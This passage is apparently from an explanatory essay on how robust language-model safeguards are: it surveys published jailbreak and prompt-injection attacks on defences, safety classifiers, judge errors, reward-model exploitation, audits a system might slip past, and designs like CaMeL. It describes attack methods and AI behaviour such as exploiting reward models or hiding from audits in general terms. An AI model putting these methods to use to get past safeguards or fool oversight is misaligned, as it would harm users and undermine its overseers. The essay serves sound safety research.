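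Rando and colleagues said robustness is harder to define for language models, because nobody can state exactly what makes an answer harmful. They said it is also harder to achieve, partly because adversarial training needs a program that can produce strong attacks on demand, and human experts still find better attacks on text than programs do. They said it is harder to measure too, because companies often change their models without announcing it, so one researcher can't repeat another's test. They found most of these difficulties in six areas of research, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. The 2026 conference version has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

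Rando and colleagues also respond to the objection that the problems may only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. They see value in attacks on real products when the potential harm is clear, but they think a field that can't solve small, exact problems is unlikely to solve large, vague ones. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because some answers are unacceptable whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that a model can express the same dangerous knowledge in many ways. They add that detectors that look for warning signs inside a model resemble earlier detectors for altered images, which attackers eventually beat.

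Two other objections matter more for judging what has happened since. The first is that a company may not need a robust model if enough other safeguards surround it. Rando and colleagues accept that these safeguards help users, but object that they make systems too complicated and secretive for outsiders to test properly. The second is that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case behaviour has barely improved.

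### Twelve published defences

The strongest evidence for the pessimists came in October 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers had usually tested such defences with a fixed list of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power and not adapted to the defence.

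Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Some of the automated attacks followed gradients. Others used a language model that proposed attacks and learned from their scores to write better ones, or an evolutionary search that kept changing the most promising attempts. The team also ran an online contest with more than 500 human attackers. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

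| Approach | Defence | Meant to stop | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
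| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Beaten in every case |

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences, because they tested each one on tasks its developers had chosen. Comparing fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defence is more useful. Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, compared with 96% for the adaptive attack. Image classifiers that developers trained only on weak, ready-made perturbations had shown the same gap years earlier.

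Attacks on MELON show that keeping a defense secret can provide little protection. MELON runs the model twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with a harmless one. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from something the model read rather than from the user. An attack designed without knowledge of this check still succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing about it raised the rate to 95%.

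Human contestants did even better than the automated attacks. On a selection of tasks and defences that both attempted, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively found a successful attack in every case. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still be easy for a person to beat.

These results support Rando and colleagues' view that worst-case robustness has barely improved, at least for defences of these kinds. But Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They allowed their attackers a lot of computing power, and they do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of chips can break it in a day. When they attacked the filters, their program also had access to the filter's confidence in each decision.

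### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used separate models to safeguard its main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier reads each prompt and another reads the answer as the main model writes it. The second classifier updates its estimate of the danger after every token and cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high.

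The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses the constitution to write thousands of harmless and harmful examples. Other programs then translate and reword these examples and disguise them with known jailbreaks, and the classifiers train on the results. When a new danger appears, the developers can change the constitution and generate new examples.

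To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. They had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent over 3,000 hours trying, with a central estimate of 4,720. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives, and nobody got more than six with about the same detail.

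One report had seemed to succeed because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly signaled the system to stop. A safeguard depends on the ordinary software around it as well as on the robustness of its models.

The early version also refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in its training, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 95% figure came from automated tests, which are easier to pass than a contest with human attackers. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system, some participants succeeded.

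Anthropic's later tests found more weaknesses. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had exploited the split between the two classifiers, because some answers looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt. The researchers therefore built a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, and then two systems based on the same idea that need less compute. A "serious break" in the table is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

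| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Internal probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

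The two systems that use less computation screen everything quickly and examine only suspicious conversations closely. Many false alarms are acceptable in the quick check, because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the last system, the quick check is a linear probe, which works like the simple "cat" classifier but uses the main model's internal values instead of pixels. The main model has already computed those values, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe in Anthropic's system sent about 5.5% of conversations on to the larger classifier.

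The probe also tended to make different mistakes from the separate classifier, so combining the two caught more attacks than either did alone. Two separate classifiers made more similar mistakes, and combining them helped less.

The drop in cost is much more certain than the gain in robustness. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found one serious break, too few to estimate a reliable rate. If that system were as weak as the first one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

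No attacker in Anthropic's reward programme found a method that got either of the two lower-compute systems to answer all eight questions. But expert attackers outside the programme, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the system that uses a small classifier and then a larger one. A reward programme can show that a safeguard stops its participants, but other attackers may have more skill or better software.

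Some attacks on the older system also made the main model much less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack that disguises both prompt and answer, and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers in this way may receive bad advice. Cunningham and colleagues still expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's ability less. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 kept most of its ability, which suggests this concern is justified.

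### How long an expert needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures the strength of safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a public method, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. Both attacks were designed to get help with biological weapons, and both worked well.

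This fortyfold increase is the clearest sign that attacks have become harder. But it compares only two systems, in one of the areas that companies defend most heavily, so it does not mean that safeguards improve fortyfold every six months. The institute found much weaker protection in other areas, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. It also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

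The institute credits the progress to added layers of protection, such as better safety training, separate monitors and faster repair of known weaknesses. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The effort a company put into its defences mattered more. Models with downloadable parameters benefited least, because users can easily remove their safety training and switch off any monitors.

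Attackers have improved since that report. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The institute later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Six hours is close to the time for the stronger system in 2025, but that attack concerned biology, so the two figures do not show whether safeguards improved in between.

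Claude Fable 5 did better in testing before its release. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It also acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to suspend both worldwide. The restrictions lasted 19 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* attributes the ban to a jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the requests involved, but it also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Even a jailbreak that is not universal can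 therefore cause serious trouble for a company, and fixing it can make the model less useful.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked several companies' models with the same methods, which allows a fairer comparison of their safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. The researchers tested the attacks on harmful requests about cybersecurity and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

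| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The experts mostly exploited the same weak areas that the random search had found, but 77% of their attacks against Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The $58 is therefore the cost for an attacker with little skill, and an experienced one could probably succeed for less.

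The $14,000 figure is a statistical estimate. If 0.3% of the random attacks the program could generate were universal, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Timm and colleagues can therefore rule out that the model is easy to break with this toolkit, but not that it can be broken with difficulty. The estimate also doesn't apply to attackers who use other methods.

All the attacks were static, meaning that the attacker did not adjust them after seeing how the model responded. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods, including the institute's February technique, because running them against every model would have cost too much. Gleave said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. Nasr and colleagues criticised other researchers for relying on static attacks. The leaderboard is therefore strong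 evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that the other two were secure.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the UK institute had developed one in six hours. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime, so the two groups may not have tested the same system. But a model could easily pass the leaderboard's test and still fail against an expert who keeps adjusting the attack.

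*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) is far more optimistic than FAR.AI's 2023 post. It argues that every weakness found in the tests belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist, so security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". This conclusion is fair for low-effort attacks built from public methods, because two companies had already stopped them, but it does not follow for adaptive attacks, which the leaderboard did not include.

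The wide gap between companies' safeguards also limits how much the best ones protect everyone else. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try another model, so the relevant measure is the effort needed to break the least protected model that is capable enough to help. Progress can be uneven even within one company. Timm and colleagues' expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model was at least as weak in every other area.

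### Unreliable judges

Most of these results rely on a language model, called a judge, to classify answers as harmful or harmless. Some early judges counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contained nothing dangerous. Rando and colleagues point out that a judge can be fooled like any other model, so an attack that gets past the safeguard may also fool the judge and be counted as a failure. A developer could even use the judge as a filter to block every answer it classifies as harmful, and the defence would then get a perfect score even if the judge had missed harmful answers.

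An automated attack that learns from a judge's scores may find answers that the judge wrongly counts as harmful instead of ways past the safeguard. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. Reward models have the same weakness as these judges.

FAR.AI measured how often its judge was wrong. The judge counted an answer as a successful jailbreak only if it passed three separate ratings, which covered whether the model had complied, whether the answer was relevant and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Timm and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 attempts and found 89% agreement. The judge wrongly reported a jailbreak in 2.3% of the cases where there was none, but it missed 23.6% of the real ones.

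An attack counts as universal only if it meets a 75% threshold, so the judge's misses could hide universal jailbreaks. An attack that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on only about 69%. In biology, the judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks, and at that rate even an attack that worked on every request would score about 67%. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the judge did find ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3. Even so, its misses may partly explain the figure of zero for Grok 4.5.

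The judge's false alarms are too rare to explain the hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its errors probably make those models look safer than they are. However, the people who labelled the answers were experts in attacking models, not in weapons, so they could tell whether an answer was specific and consistent but not whether the instructions would work. Sharma and colleagues' method has a similar limit, since it compares each answer with a list of expected details that another model wrote.

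Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general public information, Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A shared scale would make such disputes easier to settle, though companies have an interest in rating attacks on their own products as less severe.

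### Higher costs without worst-case security

Nasr and colleagues' near-total success is consistent with the long hours that attackers spent on Anthropic's classifiers. Nasr and colleagues asked whether an attacker with plenty of resources could break each defence, while the UK institute and FAR.AI asked how much work or money an attack would take. A safeguard that raises the time an attack takes from 10 minutes to seven hours still fails the first test, but it stops many people who would have succeeded before.

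The attackers also had different tasks. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, and many of their attacks had to achieve only one forbidden result at a time. Attackers in Anthropic's programme needed a method that got past several models at once, worked on a whole set of questions and still produced detailed answers. An attacker who can get one bad answer out of a system may still be unable to use that system for a long project.

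Layered safeguards help most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose each of three filters misses 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, 10% do. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that every layer misses, and Nasr and colleagues found that such attackers could still get through several filters combined. More filters of the same kind may therefore add little, while a probe that reads a model's internal activations may add more.

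Attackers authorized by Anthropic needed 198,000 attempts to find one serious break in its last system. An ordinary customer who made even a small fraction of those attempts would risk a ban of the kind Redwood Research proposed. That risk is much smaller once someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the first try, so a company also has to find and fix such jailbreaks quickly.

On this evidence, the claim that there has been no progress is wrong if progress means making attacks harder. The best-defended models are far harder to attack than the worst-defended ones, and some companies achieved this within about a year while refusing few extra requests. The claim by Rando and colleagues is much stronger if progress means that no determined attacker can succeed. The UK institute broke every system in its 2025 report, and no test since then has shown that a leading model would withstand an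 attacker with enough time and skill.

Making safeguards harder to break can still be valuable. The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. It expects the delay to be temporary, because developing a model with any given ability becomes cheaper over time, and someone will eventually release one without good safeguards.

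There is much less evidence of progress on prompt injection. Ten of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were meant to stop it, and the strongest results for layered safeguards concern weapons and cyberattacks. A filter can treat detailed questions about making a nerve agent as suspicious whoever asks them, because few people have a harmless reason to ask. An injected instruction, however, may only tell the model to delete a file or send an email, which users often want it to do. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked so ordinary that a filter could not block them without also blocking a lot of legitimate work.

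## Which alignment strategies need robust models

The fifth premise of the argument from slow progress is that strategies which need robust models will fail. Whether that is true of a particular strategy depends on what it requires of its helper models and how much pressure they face. Customers put pressure on a safeguard by typing prompts. In most alignment proposals, the pressure on a helper model comes from the main system or from the training process that shapes it, and developers have some control over how strong that pressure gets.

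### The attacker in each strategy

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates five kinds of alignment method by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. The ratings are Gleave and colleagues' judgements from 2023, not measurements.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
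| Debate and recursive reward modelling | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification of an imitator | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

With a reward model, the training process is the attacker, so the reward model's errors can be exploited even if the main system doesn't intend to cheat. Gleave and colleagues mention reward models that gave high scores to gibberish. The main system learns to produce more of whatever the reward model wrongly scores highly, and it continues to do so after training ends.

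Debate and recursive reward modelling are designed for tasks that people can't judge unaided. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on easier tasks help people score harder ones. The main system still trains on the overseer's verdict, so the incentive to fool the overseer is as strong as before. These methods can help when a system has learned to trick people, but not when the same answer fools both the people and the models assisting them. In recursive reward modelling, a model trained on wrong verdicts may then help people score harder tasks.

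Imitation removes most of the incentive to attack other models, because the system trains to match a fixed set of demonstrations and has no score to inflate. It usually fails by copying its examples too closely, which is fairly harmless. It would become an attacker only if it somehow developed goals of its own and started hiding them from other models. The drawback is that imitation stops at roughly human performance.

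Iterated amplification tries to go further. Developers start with a model that imitates people, let copies of it split up harder questions and answer the parts, train a new model to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process. The main system is unusually well placed to exploit its helper's weaknesses, since the two are versions of the same model, but it gains nothing by doing so, because a bad answer from a copy spoils its own. The danger is that an accidental error will spread. If a question has 1,000 parts and each has a 0.1% chance of making the copy that answers it go wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one copy does, and others may build on its bad answer.

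Auditing tools only check the main system, by searching for bad behaviour or examining its internal workings. A system that expects an audit and has long-term aims might try to pass it, but it can't practise against the tools and has little direct control over its own parameters. However, developers are unlikely to abandon an expensive system after one failed audit, so they adjust the training and try again, which can select for a dangerous system that the audit misses. If every version is dangerous and the audit has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%.

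On these ratings, the fifth premise is too broad. It fits the first two rows best, where training directly rewards the main system for exploiting a helper's mistakes. But the two lowest-risk methods also achieve less, because imitation doesn't take a system far beyond human ability, and an audit can reject a misaligned system but doesn't produce an aligned one.

### Whether fresh feedback repairs a reward model

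In the discussion of FAR.AI's post on LessWrong, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed the high rating for reward models. His objection concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains on the reward model's scores. If the system finds a kind of bad answer that the reward model overrates, it will give that answer more often, so people will see it when they rate new answers. They will mark it down, and the developers will retrain the reward model to stop overrating it. The system may then find another kind of bad answer that the reward model overrates, but the same process can correct that too.

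On this view, the reward model only has to match people's judgement of the answers that the current system gives, rather than be robust on every input. New ratings have to arrive often enough to keep it accurate as the system changes. If the reward model is less robust, developers need more ratings. Greenblatt expected companies to reduce that need for commercial reasons, and thought larger models already learned more from each rating. The process still requires that the answers don't fool the raters, which he considered a separate problem.

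Gleave agreed with much of this, but thought the reward model could need an enormous number of corrections. Suppose an answer can have any combination of 20 misleading features, and each combination fools the reward model. If each correction teaches the reward model to ignore one feature wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction fixes only one combination, it takes 2^20, or about a million, and each additional feature doubles that number. If the number grew that fast, Gleave said, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the system directly. He also saw no reason why this accidental adversarial training should work better than the deliberate kind, which has left models vulnerable.

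KataGo's nine rounds of attack and retraining support Gleave's argument, because the next adversary usually won with a slightly different ring of stones. But the researchers trained each adversary at length against a frozen opponent. In Greenblatt's scheme, developers would update the reward model before the main system had optimized against it that much.

Gleave also worried about what the system learns before people notice a trick. Suppose the system gives a million answers during training, people rate a random 1% of them, and one answer in 10,000 uses the trick. The reward model rewards the trick about 100 times. People see it about once on average, with a 37% chance that they never see it. Gleave feared that such rewards could build up a part of the system that works against its developers. Later penalties might remove that part, or might only train it to hide better.

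Greenblatt did not see why a system that exploits its reward model would be dangerous rather than just less useful. He argued that exploiting a reward model takes little intelligence, so the problem should appear early, and companies would have strong reasons to fix it. He also doubted that occasional training on exploits would change how a system behaves elsewhere. The exchange produced no experiment that could settle this.

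The two later disagreed less. Gleave agreed that the main problem with ordinary training from human feedback is cost, and that the worst result was probably a system that moves from one trick to the next without becoming useful. His objection remained strongest for debate and similar methods, because people can't correct answers they can't judge. A helper that said "I don't know" when given a misleading input might avoid this problem. Gleave thought such a helper would be hard to build, but easier than a fully robust one.

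He also suggested a way to avoid rewarding the tricks that people catch. Developers would train the system against the current reward model and collect human ratings of the result. They would then discard that system, return to an earlier copy and train it with the corrected reward model. The final system would never have been rewarded for those tricks, but the process would take more ratings and computation. The amount of extra ratings and computation would give a rough measure of how much weak robustness matters.

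### How hard developers push

Developers can also limit the pressure on a reward model. A common method is to subtract a penalty that grows as the main system moves away from the model it started as. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the system in training and π₀ is the original model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's answer probabilities are from π₀'s, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the best solution, each answer's probability is its original probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

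Suppose a share p of the original model's answers exploit the reward model, and each scores Δ points more than an ordinary answer. After training, the odds of an exploit are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If p is one in a million and Δ is 10, a penalty with β = 1 leads to exploits in about 2% of answers. Halving β to 0.5 raises that to 99.8%, because the system is optimized harder against the same flawed reward model. Researchers call this over-optimization. Real reward models make errors of many sizes, so the decline in answer quality may be more gradual.

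Another approach is to generate N answers from a model that imitates people and keep the one with the highest score. Gleave and colleagues cite 2022 results from Gao and colleagues in which this worked about as well as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the original model. It takes too much compute for large N, and it can still select answers that exploit errors in the scoring. If one answer in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest answer, the highest-scoring of 10 answers is an exploit about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 about 63%.

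Over-optimization can also affect other kinds of helper, such as the judges whose scores guided Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks. In 2026 FAR.AI reported tests of lie detectors as helpers in training Llama and Qwen models. Larger models showed less undetected deception, provided the detector's training data covered the kind of material used to train the main model. That fits Greenblatt's view that a helper needs to be reliable mainly in the cases the system reaches during training, but developers still have to cover those cases.

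### Systems that don't aim for a high grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the need for a robust evaluator comes from the bad design choice of building a system that aims to find plans an evaluator rates highly. The evaluator could be a simulated person or a formula inside the system. Training with a reward model is different, because a system trained with scores need not end up pursuing them.

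Turner illustrates this with two children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work and good behaviour, while the other cares about working hard and behaving well. At first they act the same. As the first child gets cleverer, he finds plans that exploit gaps in his mother's judgement, so she is safe only if she can correctly judge every plan he might think of. The second child has no reason to look for those gaps.

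Searching more plans makes the problem worse even when nobody is trying to deceive the evaluator. Suppose all plans are equally good, but the evaluator's ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-rated of five plans is overrated by about 1.2 points on average, and the highest-rated of a million by about 4.9. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. A search over all possible plans would also include some that completely mislead the evaluator, such as a plan that impairs the people doing the judging.

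Turner would instead train a system to value the thing itself, such as diamonds. In Turner's example, the system considers a few plans at a time and can foresee that fooling its own judgement would produce fewer diamonds. Its values don't have to be perfect, just as a person can lose one of many habits connected with sweets and still like sweets.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, replied that this design runs into the same problem during training. Developers who mean to reward making diamonds might accidentally reward a plan that makes pictures of diamonds, and the system could then put all its ability into making pictures. Shah also pointed out that an evaluator can have errors as long as the system can't exploit them, and that debate and similar methods would still be useful for teaching a system the right values. Another critic argued that the conflict remains if the programmer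 is taken into account, because a plan that the system rates as a clever new way to make diamonds may look to the programmer like an exploit.

Turner's side answered that imperfect values need not lead to disaster, and that giving the right rewards in situations that arise in training is far easier than grading every conceivable plan. This is close to Greenblatt's position. If they are right, a reward model can have countless weaknesses that do no harm because training never reaches them. Shah objects that a few mistakes within reach could still be enough to do harm. Turner described how such training might work but acknowledged open questions, so the argument gives a reason to question the fifth premise but not a tested way around it.

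### Trying to make a model almost never fail

Other researchers have tried to get the robustness that alignment might need. In the Redwood project on fictional injuries, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a method for high-stakes settings, where a single failure could be catastrophic. One model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier rejected any that seemed even slightly likely to describe an injury. The team found they could make the classifier very strict without making the accepted continuations worse.

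Contractors then tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss. Using software that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, they fooled the original classifier about once every 13 minutes. The researchers trained the classifier on the successful attacks.

Redwood Research later concluded that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. The classifier still failed on randomly chosen passages, and adversarial training had not reduced that failure rate. After the paper came out, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

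Redwood identified several mistakes. The models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The contractors were told to make the classifier's estimate as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague reference to an injury from the day before. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with its final tools, so contractors could keep repeating the same tricks. Redwood also suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from learning to recognise the style of the attacks.

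The choice of task may matter more for alignment. The classifier could fail because it didn't understand that someone had been hurt. Redwood was more worried about catastrophes that require skill, such as an AI system hacking its own data centre and showing the operators false information. A system that can do this should also be able to refrain from it. Redwood therefore proposed tasks in which a model can fail only if it understands how to do the forbidden thing.

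This distinction makes image classifiers weaker evidence about alignment, because a network that mistakes a cat for guacamole is also failing to understand its input. However, Redwood had not yet shown that skilled misbehaviour is easier to prevent. The team still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches to high-stakes alignment. It took the result as evidence that a project that makes many mistakes will struggle to achieve robustness, but as little evidence about a better-run project on a more suitable task.

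### Designs that expect a model to be fooled

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) protects an AI agent from prompt injection without requiring its models to recognise an attack. It separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted material, and tracks where every piece of data came from (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

Suppose a user asks an agent to find meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague. The planning model sees this request but not the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has a second, quarantined model summarise them, and sends the summary. The quarantined model can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the summary without showing it to the planning model. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may be completely fooled, but the program still has no step that deletes files.

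*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes but can't add new ones.

An attacker might still change the data used in a permitted step, for example by putting a false email address in the notes. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, and checks a security policy before using a tool. A policy could stop the agent from sending private notes to an address taken from an untrusted document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this protection as the property that changing data labelled as untrusted can't affect any value that passes a test for being trusted.

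These guarantees don't depend on how robust the models are. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as treating the language model as a black box, so rewording an attack doesn't by itself defeat the protection. This is a major advantage over Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL is much more secure than both on a standard test of agents and loses comparatively little usefulness.

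The loss is greatest when an agent can't know what to do until it has read untrusted material. A user who says "do whatever this email asks" wants the email to control the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a basic limit of the two-model design. It also finds the data policies hard to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but the effect of a mouse click depends on what is on the screen. False information can also make such an agent take the wrong branch of an otherwise valid plan.

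The guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. One agent may put untrusted text into a request to another, which then treats the whole request as a trusted instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated such an attack and designed a version that keeps instructions and untrusted data separate when they pass between agents. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent separately. None succeeded against the new version. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark, so it does not measure how often an attacker who knew about the gap could succeed. The new version made the agents less useful, but the loss was smaller with more capable models and modest with the strongest.

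CaMeL shows that a system can tolerate a fooled model if developers can limit what that model's output may affect. The approach still needs a trustworthy planner, user and set of policies. It is also harder to apply to a reward model, because the main system is trained on the reward model's judgements of untrusted answers, and blocking their influence would block the training.

Tools used only for auditing can be kept more separate from the main system than helpers used in training. Gleave and colleagues recommend that developers prevent the main system from querying these tools and avoid training it on their results. They also suggest using several kinds of tool, so that one can detect a problem after the system has fooled another. An attack might still fool several tools at once, but the main system would have fewer chances to discover it. Where training depends on a helper's output, Gleave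 and colleagues suggest optimizing the main system less strongly against the helper, for instance by starting with imitation learning and limiting how far the system moves from that starting point.

### Misuse prevention

A company that wants to prevent customers from misusing its model still needs to resist hostile input. CaMeL trusts the user's request, which in this case is the attack. The developer also can't reduce the adversarial pressure by changing the training process, because the pressure comes from people outside the company. Redwood Research's earlier plan for AI monitors and customer bans shows that no single model has to be robust, but the system as a whole must still prevent people who seek dangerous help from getting it.

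*Buck's Shortform* divides misuse into two problems that need different solutions. In one, AI gives weak actors dangerous abilities without improving other people's defences by as much. In the other, it gives people who are already powerful much more power over everyone else, as when a government's leaders use AI to seize permanent control.

Resistance to jailbreaks helps far more against customers with few resources than against a government that controls the model. Such a government can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, so it may not need a jailbreak. A customer has to get past the company's defenses, and layered classifiers may be enough to prevent an attack even if an expert could eventually beat them.

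## From an unsolved problem to a funding decision

Robustness may have improved slowly because the problem is intractable, because the benchmark defines the problem badly, or because nobody has yet tried the methods that would solve it. Each explanation supports a different funding decision. If the problem is intractable, the money would do more good elsewhere. If the benchmark is badly defined, funders should support research on more realistic attackers, and if the right methods are untried, they should give grants to people with unusual ideas. The evidence for each explanation is incomplete, so funders have to give some weight to all three.

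### How far the stall should move a funder

Suppose a funder starts by considering the three explanations equally likely, then estimates how likely a stall would be under each. The numbers in this example are invented. Because the starting probabilities are equal, Bayes' rule gives each explanation's updated probability as the chance of a stall under that explanation divided by the sum of all three chances.

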